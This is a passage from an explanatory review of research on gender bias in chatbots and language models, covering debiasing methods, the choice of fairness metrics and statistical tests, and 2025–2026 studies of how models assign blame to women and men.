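If the training dialogues cause the gap, balancing them should shrink it. Liu and colleagues tested this with counterpart data augmentation. They copied every training exchange that contained a listed word, replaced each listed word with its counterpart in both the message and the reply, and added the copy to the training set. The set grew from about 2.6 million exchanges to 4.2 million.

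With a perfect word list, each exchange about a man would be matched by the same exchange about a woman, with only the gendered words changed. A chatbot that learned this set perfectly would give matching replies, such as "he's a real one" and "she's a real one". An offence gap could then arise only if the classifier rated those two replies differently.

The offence gap fell from 3.3 points to 1.5 but was still statistically significant. The gap in strongly negative replies disappeared, going from +0.44 points to −0.01. The gap in strongly positive replies widened from −0.09 points to −0.19, so female-framed messages drew about two fewer such replies per thousand, up from one.

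The classifier and gaps in the word list could each account for part of the remaining 1.5 points. The list has no first names, so a dialogue that insults "Jessica" without using any listed word has no counterpart about a man.

Liu and colleagues also tried a more forceful method, called word embedding regularization. A chatbot represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. The researchers added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

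L = L_original + k Σ ‖e_w − e_w′‖

Here e_w and e_w′ are the embeddings of a word and its partner, such as "he" and "she", and k sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows with the difference between the two embeddings, so training makes them more similar until the chatbot processes both words in almost the same way.

Liu, Wang and colleagues repeated both methods on their Twitter and Reddit models. Each cell below gives the offence rate for male-framed messages, the rate for female-framed messages, and the gap in percentage points, in that order.

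| Model | Original | Swapped dialogues added | Embeddings pushed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, first study | 36.8%, 40.1% (+3.3) | 35.8%, 37.3% (+1.5) | 23.0%, 23.0% (0.0) |
| Twitter, follow-up | 17.5%, 22.3% (+4.8) | 30.8%, 32.1% (+1.3) | 24.1%, 24.1% (0.0) |
| Reddit films, follow-up | 21.3%, 27.3% (+6.0) | 38.3%, 52.9% (+14.6) | 48.1%, 48.1% (0.0) |

On Twitter data, adding swapped dialogues reduced the gap in both studies. This is the best evidence in these papers that the training dialogues cause part of the gap. On Reddit data, the same method more than doubled the gap, which unbalanced training data alone cannot explain.

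The other Reddit figures suggest that the retrained model relied on a few stock replies. Its wording became less varied, and its replies averaged 0.8 career words for female-framed messages, compared with 0.3 for male-framed ones. An average that high is hard to reach unless the model repeats the same phrases. If the classifier flagged one stock reply and the model gave it mainly to female-framed messages, that reply alone could account for most of the 14.6 points.

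The Twitter results should also be read cautiously, because each figure comes from a single trained model. In the first study, the gap fell by 1.8 points after retraining, not much more than the 1.5-point difference between the two original, untreated Twitter models. In the follow-up, the gap fell by 3.5 points, but the offence rate for male-framed messages rose from 17.5% to 30.8%. The added dialogues had changed the chatbot's general behaviour as well as its treatment of gender. Training each version five or ten times would show how much of the change is due to the method.

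Pushing the embeddings together eliminates the gap in every case, but only because the chatbot gives nearly the same reply to both versions. When one message mentioned a sick boy and its partner a sick girl, the Twitter model answered both with "I don't think she is." The Reddit model met the equal-averages definition of fairness, but its offence rate for male-framed messages more than doubled, to 48%.

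### A chatbot trained to pass the test

Liu, Wang and colleagues wanted a chatbot that could still use "he" and "she" correctly without being ruder about one gender than the other. Their method, adversarial learning, trains a model against a second program built to detect its mistakes.

1. They collected sentences that mention only one gender, then removed any that were offensive, strongly positive or strongly negative, or that contained a career or family word.
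2. They trained a network on these sentences to split each one into two parts: features that show its gender and features that carry the rest of its meaning.
3. They then trained the chatbot so that one classifier could identify the gender from the first part of its replies, while a second classifier could not identify it from the other part.
4. They stopped when the chatbot passed the fairness test on a separate set of message pairs.

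The offence gap fell to 0.5 points on Twitter data and 0.4 on Reddit data, and neither gap is statistically significant. The offence rates also fell, to about 13% and 18% respectively. Unlike the embedding method, this method kept the replies varied.

However, the scoring tools helped to produce this result. The offence classifier and the sentiment tool selected the training sentences in the first step, and a test built on the same measures determined when training stopped. The chatbot's success on those measures is therefore weak evidence about bias that they miss. The separation was also incomplete, because on Twitter data a classifier still identified a sentence's gender correctly 68% of the time from the features that should not have revealed it.

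The replies to the message about the sick child show what such scores can miss. The new chatbot wrote "He is a very handsome man" when the child was a boy. When the child was a girl, it wrote that it loved her and twice called her a beautiful woman. Neither reply is offensive, but both comment on a sick child's looks.

### Chinese pronouns in prompts and in real chats

Researchers can avoid swapping words in existing messages by writing both versions of a prompt from the start. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, by an unrelated team (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), does this with two written Chinese words for "they". The default, 他们, covers men, mixed groups and people of unstated gender, while 她们 refers only to women. The two sound the same and differ only in writing.

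The researchers gave ten Chinese language models the beginnings of sentences, such as "They usually" and "They believe", with each pronoun. Some prompts also named one of 240 social groups, such as "As Shanghainese, they are". The researchers scored the continuations for sentiment with three tools and for toxicity with Perspective API. The women in this study are the people discussed, and the models completed sentences instead of replying to a user.

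In several models, the feminine pronoun led to higher toxicity scores than the default one, particularly in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. In the instruction-tuned models, negative sentiment was about equally likely after either pronoun.

The default pronoun often includes women, so the study compares groups that contain only women with groups of any kind, not women with men. The feminine pronoun is also rarer, and writers use it when the sex of the group is relevant. A model may have learned it from texts about sexism or women's rights, which contain more hostile vocabulary. One of the paper's examples is a continuation saying that women are often labelled "bad women". That sentence may describe a prejudice without endorsing it, but a toxicity tool could still give it a high toxicity score.

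Fixed templates can still produce odd text. The researchers combined every group, including "males" and "fat man", with both pronouns, so some prompts referred to men with a female pronoun. Such prompts are a small part of the total.

The researchers discarded continuations that were very short or repetitive. For all ten models, they discarded more after the feminine pronoun than after the default one, which suggests the models had more difficulty continuing from the feminine pronoun. For Qwen-Plus, they kept 82% of continuations after the default pronoun and 70% after the feminine one. The toxicity comparison covers only the continuations they kept, so the filter may have changed the gap.

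Liu, Li and colleagues tested whether the pattern also occurs in ordinary use by extracting 4,079 Chinese sentences containing "we" or "they" from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Of the 1,570 sentences with "they", only 65 used the feminine pronoun. Those 65 sentences had slightly higher odds of negative sentiment and higher toxicity scores, but the confidence intervals overlap. About 86% of the sentences extracted came from conversations with GPT-3.5, an old model, and none came from the ten Chinese models in the main experiment.

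A sample of 65 feminine sentences is too small to reveal a gap the size of those in the Twitter studies. If 20% of the sentences were negative, the margin of error for the feminine sentences alone would be about 10 percentage points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap, the researchers would need about 1,600 feminine sentences, roughly 25 times as many as they found.

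## How much depends on the choice of metric?

With the chatbot, the messages and the scoring tool fixed, a researcher still has to decide how to calculate a gap from the scores. The same gap can look large or small depending on whether the researcher divides one rate by the other or subtracts them, and this choice can even change which of two chatbots looks worse.

### One gap in three units

The generative chatbot's gender gap is far larger for strongly negative replies (61%) than for offensive ones (9%) when measured in relative terms, as Liu and colleagues do, but smaller when measured in percentage points.

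A standardised difference divides the gap by the typical spread of the individual scores:

d = (x̄_B − x̄_A) / √((S_A² + S_B²)/2)

A again stands for male-framed messages and B for female-framed ones. For the generative chatbot's offence rate, this gives 0.03335 / 0.486, or about 0.07.

| Gap (female-framed minus male-framed) | Relative | Percentage points | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, offensive | +9.1% | +3.3 | +0.069 |
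| Generative, strongly negative | +60.9% | +0.4 | +0.045 |
| Generative, strongly positive | −3.4% | −0.1 | −0.006 |
| Retrieval, offensive | +12.7% | +2.7 | +0.064 |
| Retrieval, strongly negative | +5.5% | +0.1 | +0.007 |
| Retrieval, strongly positive | −6.8% | −0.8 | −0.025 |

The retrieval chatbot has the larger offence gap in relative terms, but the generative chatbot has the larger one in percentage points and in standardised units.

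A relative gap also depends on which outcome the researcher counts. "61% more strongly negative replies" and "0.4% fewer replies that are not strongly negative" describe the same data. In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) review metrics from 146 papers on bias and warn that ratios exaggerate a gap when both scores are low and can hide one when both are high. For example, after Liu and colleagues retrained the generative chatbot on swapped dialogues, its relative gap in career words grew from 12% to 43% and changed direction. In 300,000 replies, however, the 43% gap would amount to fewer than 20 words, compared with about 120 for the earlier 12% gap.

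By a common rule of thumb in psychology, a standardised difference of 0.2 is small, so 0.07 is very small. Suppose someone saw only the classifier's label for a reply and guessed that the message was about a woman if the label was "offensive" and about a man otherwise. They would be right 51.7% of the time.

A tiny standardised difference can still matter if the replies are rare and serious. If threats rose from 1 to 3 in every 100,000 replies, the standardised difference would be under 0.005, but their rate would have tripled. The ratio is more useful here, provided the researcher also gives the counts.

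### Significance and size

Leaving aside the sign, the Z that Liu and colleagues use is the standardised difference multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of pairs, n:

Z = d × √(n/2)

The Z-score for the offence gap would fall from 26.6 to 4.9 with 10,000 pairs, and below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, with fewer than about 1,630 pairs.

If a system counts as unfair whenever p is below 0.05, the result therefore depends partly on how many messages the researcher sent. At these offence rates, a gap of 0.25 percentage points, or one extra offensive reply in 400 messages, would be enough for a chatbot to count as unfair in a study with 300,000 pairs, while a chatbot with a gap of four points would pass in a study with 1,000.

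Czarnowska and colleagues gave the same sentences, with women's and men's names, to two sentiment classifiers built on the same language model. The p-value was 0.87 for the classifier with two categories (positive and negative) and 0.000003 for the one that also had a neutral category. This suggests that only the three-category classifier responded consistently to gender, but p-values don't measure how large the response was.

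A confidence interval shows the size of a gap and its uncertainty. To claim that the gap is negligible, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a stated margin. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to compare the average gender bias of American and Chinese language models. The averages differed by 0.01, which counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.1 (p = 0.044) but not with a margin of 0.08 (p = 0.084). Since the choice of margin can decide the result, researchers should set it before they see the data.

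### Tests for matched messages

Unlike Liu and colleagues' formula, McNemar's test uses the matching between messages. It ignores pairs in which both replies get the same label, because they give no evidence of the direction of a gap, and compares how many pairs differ in each direction.

In this invented example, two chatbots each answer 1,000 message pairs, and both reply offensively to 36.8% of the male-framed messages and 40.1% of the female-framed ones.

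| Offensive replies in the pair (invented counts) | Steady chatbot | Erratic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 328 | 148 |
| Only the reply to the female-framed message | 73 | 253 |
| Only the reply to the male-framed message | 40 | 220 |
| Neither | 559 | 379 |

If gender made no difference, each pair with differing labels would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b pairs against the woman and c against the man, the test statistic is

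z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

1. For the steady chatbot, z = 33 / √113 = 3.10, with a p-value of about 0.002.
2. For the erratic chatbot, z = 33 / √473 = 1.52, with a p-value of about 0.13.
3. The unpaired formula gives 1.52 for both chatbots, so it misses the evidence against the steady one.

In Liu and colleagues' data, the generative chatbot gave 10,005 more offensive replies for women than for men. McNemar's test on this difference would give a z of about 27 if the two replies in each pair were unrelated, and 100 if, in every pair where only one reply was offensive, it was the one for the woman.

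Some pairs differ only by chance, which inflates the count of differing pairs. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) tested six decision models, which are language models that choose among fixed options instead of writing a reply. The questions asked for a yes or no about a person, for example on a loan or a visa. Changing a man to a woman altered 34 to 110 of 3,150 answers, depending on the model. But one of the models, Jev, also changed 135 of 9,450 answers when Havinga repeated identical requests. At that rate, chance alone would alter about 45 of the 3,150 answers. Chance changes should go in both directions about equally, so they raise the count without creating a gap between men and women.

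Havinga's pairs also came from only 70 decisions, each repeated with different ages and races. Versions of one decision tend to get similar answers, so McNemar's test on all 3,150 pairs would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Havinga averaged the results within each decision and treated the 70 averages as the sample.

### A revised word list

The number of career words counted in a chatbot's replies depends on which words are on the list. In the 2019 version of *Does Gender Matter?*, the retrieval chatbot used 25.0% fewer career words after female-framed messages. In the 2020 version, the figure is 11.6%. The offence and sentiment figures did not change, so both versions evidently scored the same replies, and the revised word list is probably why the career gap fell by more than half.

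The 2020 list has 61 career words and 81 family words, and some of them could create a gap by themselves. "Manager" is on the career list and is also one of the male words that the researchers swapped, but its female counterpart, "manageress", is not on the career list. A chatbot that only repeated words from each message would therefore use more career words in reply to male-framed messages. The family list includes "fiancee" and "maternal" but not "fiance" or "paternal", which would raise the count of family words in replies about women.

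The career list can also hide a stereotype because it includes "nurse", "receptionist" and "hairdresser" along with "engineer" and "surgeon". A chatbot that suggested nursing to every woman and engineering to every man would show no gap in career words.

### Equal scores without better replies

Liu and colleagues' embedding regularization closed the generative chatbot's offence gap and also made its other scores match across genders. For both genders, the offence rate was 22.98%, the rate of strongly positive replies was 1.821%, and the rate of strongly negative replies was 0.084%. The career and family word counts also matched, and every p-value was 1.0.

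The chatbot had stopped distinguishing words such as "he" and "she", and this was enough to pass the test. A chatbot that answered every message with "I don't know" would also pass, so passing does not show that a chatbot has learned to discuss women and men with equal respect.

The chatbot's replies became less offensive, but it also lost some of its ability to discuss people's lives. Family words fell to 1.4 per thousand replies for both female-framed messages (from 35) and male-framed messages (from 22).

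Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to produce similar responses for both genders, which may make the replies less diverse, and that performance and fairness may trade off. They give no diversity scores for the retrained chatbot, so readers can't tell how much variety it lost.

In *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023) review 90 bias tests from 77 papers and raise a broader objection. Many of these tests assume, without discussion, that a good model gives the same scores for every group. But equally negative text may not affect every group equally. People more readily remember information that confirms a stereotype, so the same remark may do more harm to a group that is already stereotyped. For 22% of the tests, the reviewers could not work out what a good model was supposed to do.

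### Two measures of the same conversations

Metrics can also disagree about whether a chatbot has improved. *Hi, my name is Martha* measured the effect of a name by how often a classifier could guess the name's gender from the conversation. It also compared word use directly.

1. They ranked all words and word pieces by how much more often each appeared in conversations that opened with a woman's name.
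2. They divided the ranking into six groups, each making up about a sixth of all the text.
3. They calculated how unequally each group was used after women's and men's names, squared the six results, added them up and took the square root.

They then retrained BlenderBot3B on its own conversations, using several methods to reduce bias. Name scrambling replaced the name in each conversation with a random one. In controlled generation, they tagged each training line as gendered or neutral, then had the chatbot write only under the neutral tag. One version took its tags from the gender classifier and the other from word frequencies. Unlikelihood training penalised the chatbot for producing words it overused with one gender.

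| Version of the chatbot | Classifier bias, names (points above 50%) | Difference in word use, names | Classifier bias, self-descriptions | Offensive utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.40 | 0.098 | 2.92 | 0.23% |
| Retrained with no bias reduction | 1.10 | 0.103 | 2.47 | 0.19% |
| Name scrambling | 0.15 | 0.035 | 2.32 | 0.18% |
| Controlled, tags from classifier | 0.89 | 0.215 | 2.85 | 0.29% |
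| Controlled, tags from word frequencies | 0.12 | 0.150 | 1.75 | 0.21% |
| Unlikelihood training on whole replies | 0.34 | 0.074 | 1.26 | 0.35% |

Controlled generation with classifier tags cut classifier bias from 1.40 to 0.89 but more than doubled the difference in word use, from 0.098 to 0.215. The chatbot retrained without bias reduction is a fairer baseline than the original, because all the retrained chatbots used a simpler procedure for choosing words. Against that baseline, classifier bias fell only from 1.10 to 0.89, while the difference in word use still doubled. The fall is also weak evidence of improvement, because the researchers used the same classifier to write the training tags and to score the result.

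The two measures can disagree because the classifier responds only to wording that it has learned to associate with gender. If a chatbot mentioned broccoli twice as often after women's names, the word counts would show the difference, but the classifier might not associate the word with women. The researchers suggest that controlled generation is indirect, because the chatbot has to learn correctly which features of a line are associated with bias.

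The best method depends on the metric. Tags from word frequencies gave the lowest classifier bias for names. Name scrambling was a close second and gave the most equal word use. Unlikelihood training worked best when the speaker opened with a description such as "I am an elderly woman", but it also gave the highest offence rate. None of these metrics measures whether the replies were kinder to one gender.

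### The same text scored by different tools

Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, gave several scoring tools the same text. They had the language model GPT-3 continue two kinds of prompt: the openings of Wikipedia sentences and short templates such as "The woman is the most". They then divided the average score for prompts about women by the average for prompts about men. These are their results for continuations of ten tokens at the standard sampling setting:

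| Scoring tool | Wikipedia openings | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, toxicity | 1.83 | 1.22 |
| Perspective, toxicity | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| VADER, sentiment | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| DistilBERT, sentiment | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| Regard classifier | 1.03 | 0.99 |

A ratio above 1 is worse for women on toxicity but better for them on sentiment and regard. On the Wikipedia openings, Detoxify rated the text about women 83% more toxic than the text about men, while Perspective rated it 15% less toxic. On the templates, both tools rated the text about women more toxic, but one sentiment tool rated the text about women more positive and the other rated the text about men more positive.

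The toxicity ratio also depended on how the text was generated and scored. In tests with the older GPT-2, the ratio on the Wikipedia openings was 1.07 for continuations of 10 tokens and 1.43 for continuations of 50. Less random sampling reversed the gap at 10 tokens. The ratio was 1.14 when only the most toxic of 20 continuations counted, but 1.03 when the five most toxic counted.

Some of this variation may be chance. Akyürek and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and they sampled only five continuations per prompt for GPT-3. Ratios of low toxicity scores are also unstable, for the reason Czarnowska and colleagues give. But Detoxify and Perspective scored the same sample, so sampling chance doesn't explain why one gave a ratio of 1.83 and the other 0.85.

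### Probabilities, choices and refusals

A researcher can measure a language model's preference by averaging the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer, or by counting how often each answer is the likeliest. When Havinga asked the decision model clef-flash who had written a child's phrase that contained no clue to gender, it gave "girl" an average probability of 59% and "boy" 41%. When its likeliest answer was one of those two, it was "girl" 89% of the time. A program that always acts on the likeliest answer therefore turns a mild but consistent preference into a strong one.

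Both figures are correct. The 89% applies when an application acts on the most likely answer, and the 59% applies when it samples answers in proportion to their probabilities. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) uses both kinds of measure, and Czarnowska and colleagues recommend reporting at least one of each.

Filtering out uncertain answers can also make a model look better on one measure and worse on another. BBQ, a widely used bias test, asks questions about two people. In its ambiguous questions, the text gives no basis for choosing between them, so the correct answer is "unknown". On the ambiguous gender questions, the model granite-switch named a person 347 times and chose the one who fitted the stereotype 76% of the time. Havinga then kept only the answers that met a recommended level of confidence, which left 212. The number of stereotyped answers fell from about 264 to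 180, but their share rose to 85%.

BBQ's own score combines how often a model wrongly names someone with how one-sided those answers are:

score = (1 − share answered "unknown") × (2 × stereotyped share of the other answers − 1)

Two models can get the same bias score even if they behave very differently. The score multiplies how often a model names someone by how far those answers lean towards the stereotype. If model A answers "unknown" to 90 of 100 ambiguous questions and picks the stereotyped person in the other ten, it scores 0.1 (0.1 × 1). If model B names someone every time and picks the stereotyped person in 55 cases, its guesses are almost evenly split, but it also scores 0.1 (1 × 0.1). As *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a model that always answers "unknown" scores zero whatever biases it has.

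Refusals raise a similar problem. Guey and colleagues asked models to choose between equally qualified job candidates, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined every question. Counting refusals as unbiased answers would reward a model for not responding. Guey and colleagues left Claude out of that test's results and recommend reporting refusals separately.

### Do different tests agree about which model is worse?

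Researchers usually report only a few of the available metrics. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) reviewed 36 papers on gender bias and found that most did not measure bias in any practical task. Those that did typically used three metrics or fewer and didn't explain the choice. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that 26% of their 90 tests relied on differences in sentiment, which they consider a poor stand-in for harm.

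Orgad and Belinkov also tested a classifier that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. The separation metric compares the predictions for women and men who have the same occupation, while the sufficiency metric compares the true occupations of women and men who received the same prediction. They kept the classifier the same and changed only the test set. When they removed biographies until every occupation had equal numbers of women and men, the separation gap fell from 2.27 to 0.35, but the sufficiency gap rose from 1.94 to 9.15. When they balanced the set by repeating biographies instead, both gaps fell.

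In the largest comparison of this kind on recent models, Guey and colleagues applied ten tests of gender bias about occupations to ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The tests ranged from writing descriptions of imaginary people to choosing between job candidates. On two of the tests, including BBQ, nearly all the models almost always gave neutral answers. The researchers report finding bias on each of the other eight.

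That last result is weaker than it sounds because it averages the absolute size of each model's gap, and random error alone would put that average above zero. On one of the eight tests, the average absolute gap was 0.04, but the average signed gap was 0.00 and its direction was no more stable than chance would produce.

The signed results are more convincing, but they conflict. On a scale where positive values mean favouring men or following stereotypes, the ten models averaged +0.57 when writing descriptions of people, +0.27 when working out whom a pronoun referred to, and −0.37, in favour of women, when choosing a job candidate. A researcher could therefore report a bias in either direction for the same models, depending on the task.

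The eight tests also disagreed about which models were most biased. Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The tests' rankings gave 0.07 (p = 0.83), below the average of about 0.12 expected from eight random rankings. With so few models, the comparison could have missed weak agreement, but not strong agreement.

The tests may have ranked the models differently because the models were too similar to rank. To check, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models. For some tests, the rankings from two halves of the questions then matched more closely, but the rankings from different tests still didn't agree. This suggests that the tests measure different things, although the researchers did not run the two most consistent tests on the added models.

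The tests were also short, with 12 to 40 questions each. A standard formula estimates how many times longer a test must be to raise its reliability from r to a target r*:

k = r*(1 − r) / (r(1 − r*))

The job-candidate test had 12 questions and a reliability of 0.56. It would need about 38 questions, or 3.2 times as many, to reach 0.8. The test based on descriptions of people would need about 250, and one based on agreeing or disagreeing with statements would need about 1,000. These estimates are rough because the reliabilities are so uncertain. For the job-candidate test, the 95% interval for reliability runs from −0.54 to 0.97.

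## Do the chatbots of 2025 and 2026 answer women worse?

When recent chatbots judge a personal conflict, they tend to side with women. Studies from 2026 found that chatbots blame a man more than a woman for the same behaviour, and blame people more for treating a woman badly than for treating a man badly. Outside conflicts, the differences are smaller and mixed, and a few still disadvantage women. Little of this work counts offensive replies, so it does not retest the early finding that chatbots replied more offensively to messages about women.

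### Why researchers now score blame and empathy

Offensive replies have become too rare to compare easily. Suppose a chatbot replies offensively to 0.2% of messages about men, and its rate for messages about women is 9% higher, the relative gap Liu and colleagues found for their generative chatbot. A researcher would need about a million message pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. By contrast, if a chatbot puts full blame on 83% of men and 60% of women, fewer than 60 pairs are enough to detect the difference.

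Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, also argue that counting refusals reveals little, because current models answer nearly every harmless request. Any unequal treatment has to be in the tone or confidence of the answer. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, argue that a test for toxic language will miss a bias in someone's favour, because such a bias contains no hostility.

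Some researchers still measure toxicity by gender, but their results can be hard to interpret. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on BOLD, a set of text openings for a model to continue. They combined the toxicity and sentiment of the text about women and men into one fairness score from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3 both scored 0.37, GPT-4.1 scored 0.51, Claude 4 Sonnet 0.67 and a small Llama model 0.78. Readers cannot tell from a score of 0.37 which gender the model wrote about more harshly, or whether it wrote much toxic text at all. The 2026 study of Chinese pronouns does report the direction of the difference. Several models wrote more toxic text after the feminine "they" than after the default one.

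### GAMA-Bench

*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) introduced GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 scenarios in which the user admits to behaving badly.

1. Language models wrote short scenes of misconduct, with placeholders for the wrongdoer and the person affected.
2. Other models checked that each scene was realistic, had no hints of gender, matched the intended severity and showed a clear wrong.
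3. The researchers had the remaining scenes rewritten as first-person posts, with the wrongdoer as the narrator.
4. They removed near-duplicates, and experts discarded posts with unnatural wording or leftover clues to gender.
5. A program added the genders.

In one scenario, a couple train together for bird-imitation competitions, and the user secretly listens to the partner's practice recordings. One version begins "I am a woman" and mentions a boyfriend, and the other begins "I am a man" and mentions a girlfriend. The user ends the post by asking whether their reaction was reasonable and what the partner should do.

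The intimate scenarios cover control of money, invasion of privacy, emotional blackmail, mild violence and interference with a partner's career. The public scenarios include false accusations, stolen credit at work and disputes between strangers. They vary only the user's gender and leave the other person's unstated.

The researchers tested ten models. Two each came from OpenAI (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) and Alibaba (Qwen3 and Qwen3.5), and the other four were Kimi 2.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiniMax M2.7 and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. Each model answered each version once. Gemini 3 Pro then acted as an LLM judge and scored the replies on six measures. Averaging the ten models' published results gives these figures, with each gap as women minus men:

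| Measure | Intimate: men | Intimate: women | Gap | Public: men | Public: women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that put full blame on the user | 82.8% | 59.8% | −23.0 | 69.1% | 62.8% | −6.3 |
| Share of the reply that corrects or lectures | 67.6% | 53.3% | −14.3 | 47.4% | 38.5% | −8.9 |
| Share of the reply that empathises with the user | 11.7% | 20.7% | +9.0 | 16.7% | 20.8% | +4.1 |
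| Punitive words, such as "toxic" | 9.4 | 6.1 | −3.3 | 5.5 | 4.3 | −1.2 |
| Therapeutic words, such as "insecure" | 2.4 | 3.7 | +1.3 | 2.4 | 3.4 | +0.9 |
| Severity of the warning, from 1 to 5 | 3.09 | 2.69 | −0.40 | 2.39 | 2.35 | −0.04 |

In intimate conflicts, all ten models were harsher on men by every measure. The blame gap ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37.4 for Doubao. Kimi had little room for a larger gap, because it fully blamed 96% of the men and 88% of the women. The average blame gap was 19 points for mild violence and 26 for invasion of privacy. Gaps generally shrank as the misconduct became more serious, but they did not disappear.

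In public conflicts, the models warned women and men about equally strongly, and the other gaps were smaller. Si and colleagues tested four of the six measures for significance (punitive words, therapeutic words, empathy and lecturing), but not blame, and found a p-value below 0.05 for every model in both kinds of conflict. If about half of the scenarios are public, and the two sets of replies are treated as unrelated, the standard error of one model's blame gap in public conflicts is about 2.6 points. The gaps of 1.8 points for Kimi, 2.6 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for Doubao could therefore each be due to chance, although all ten models are unlikely to lean the same way by chance.

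In one of the paper's examples, a truck driver pretends to have trembling hands so that another driver will reverse along a cliff road. Kimi told the woman that this was "a masterclass in de-escalation under pressure", but told the man, "The manipulation is a problem." The researchers could run Kimi only at a setting that makes its replies quite random, so another attempt might have produced a less striking contrast.

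### Did the judge create the gap?

Si and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score all the replies again. Ten models, two kinds of conflict and six measures gave 120 gaps to compare. The two judges' scores showed the same direction for 117 of them (97.5%). GPT-5.4's scores gave an average blame gap in intimate conflicts of 27 points instead of 23, and an empathy gap of 12 points instead of 9.

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.96 between the two judges' gaps, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems because it pools word counts, where the gaps are about 1 to 6, with percentages, where they reach 40. Two judges who agreed only that the percentage gaps are bigger than the word-count gaps would still show a high correlation.

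A more serious weakness is that the instructions revealed the user's gender to both judge models by including the original conflict and identifying the wrongdoer. If both models apply a stricter standard to men, they might classify the same sentence as condemnation when it addresses a man and as advice when it addresses a woman. Agreement between the models cannot rule out this shared bias.

The researchers therefore asked three volunteers with backgrounds in sociology to compare 200 pairs of replies, each pair containing one model's answers to both versions of a scenario. The volunteers did not see the original message, the user's gender, the model's name or the judge's scores. They chose which reply was more punitive, more therapeutic, more instructive and more blaming, or called a tie. The judge's choice matched the volunteers' majority choice in 76% to 83% of pairs, depending on the measure.

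The volunteers could still have guessed the gender from some replies. Kimi's reply to the truck driver mentions "a woman alone in a massive rig", and a reply that refers to "your girlfriend" also gives a strong clue. The published results include only how often the volunteers agreed with the judge, not how often they found the reply to the man harsher. These results are good evidence that the judge responded to differences people can see, but weaker evidence for the size of the gap.

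### The partner's gender

The intimate scenarios always swap the genders of both partners, so a man who wronged his girlfriend becomes a woman who wronged her boyfriend. The 23-point gap could therefore arise because the models are more lenient toward women, stricter about harm to women, or both.

In a study from October 2026, Sharma and colleagues varied the user's gender and the other party's gender separately. They took 11,270 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They kept posts with exactly one other party and at least 70% agreement among readers. GPT-4o then rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of the two genders. Four models gave a verdict on every version.

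Changing one person's gender altered 5% to 19% of verdicts, depending on the model, and 64% to 73% of those changes were in the woman's favour. The researchers call this a "women-are-wonderful" effect, a psychology term for people's tendency to evaluate women more favourably than men.

They estimated the effect of each person's gender with a logistic regression, which works with the odds of blame (the probability of blame divided by the probability of no blame). In the table, 0.65 means the odds fell to 65% of their previous value, and 9.2 means they rose to 9.2 times that value.

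| Model | Odds of blame when the user becomes a woman | Odds of blame when the other party becomes a woman | Other party's effect divided by user's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | × 0.65 | × 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | × 0.48 | × 8.1 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | × 0.74 | × 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen-32B | × 0.91 | × 2.7 | 11.1 |

The last column compares the regression coefficients, which are the logarithms of the odds ratios. The paper's statement that the other party's gender had roughly 3 to 11 times the effect of the user's refers to the size of these coefficients, not to the number of verdicts that changed.

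The effects look smaller in percentage points because most verdicts stayed the same regardless of gender. The published counts for Llama imply that making the other party a woman raised the rate of blame by about 4 points, and that making the user a woman lowered it by about 1. For Qwen, the corresponding increase is roughly 8 to 10 points and the decrease roughly 1 to 3.

The regression can also divide up a swap like the one in GAMA-Bench. Let β_user be the change in the log-odds of blame when the user becomes a woman, and β_other the change when the other party does. Then

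log-odds(man who wronged a woman) − log-odds(woman who wronged a man) = β_other − β_user.

For GPT-5 mini, this is 2.22 − (−0.43) = 2.65, and the other party's gender accounts for 2.22 of it, or 84%. The share is 74% for Llama, 81% for DeepSeek and 92% for Qwen. If the ten models in GAMA-Bench behave similarly, most of their 23-point gap comes from stricter judgement of harm to a girlfriend, not from leniency toward a woman who misbehaves. The public scenarios fit this explanation, since only the user's gender changes there and the blame gap falls to 6 points. But those scenarios also involve different kinds of misconduct, which could explain part of the drop.

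Changing one person's gender in a romantic conflict also turns a different-sex couple into a same-sex one, or the reverse. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts about relationships that were clearly not romantic. The other party's gender still had a significant effect in all four models. The user's gender did in three, and narrowly missed significance in Qwen (p = 0.057). The imbalance between the two effects was smaller for these posts, with the ratio for Llama falling from 2.9 to 1.9.

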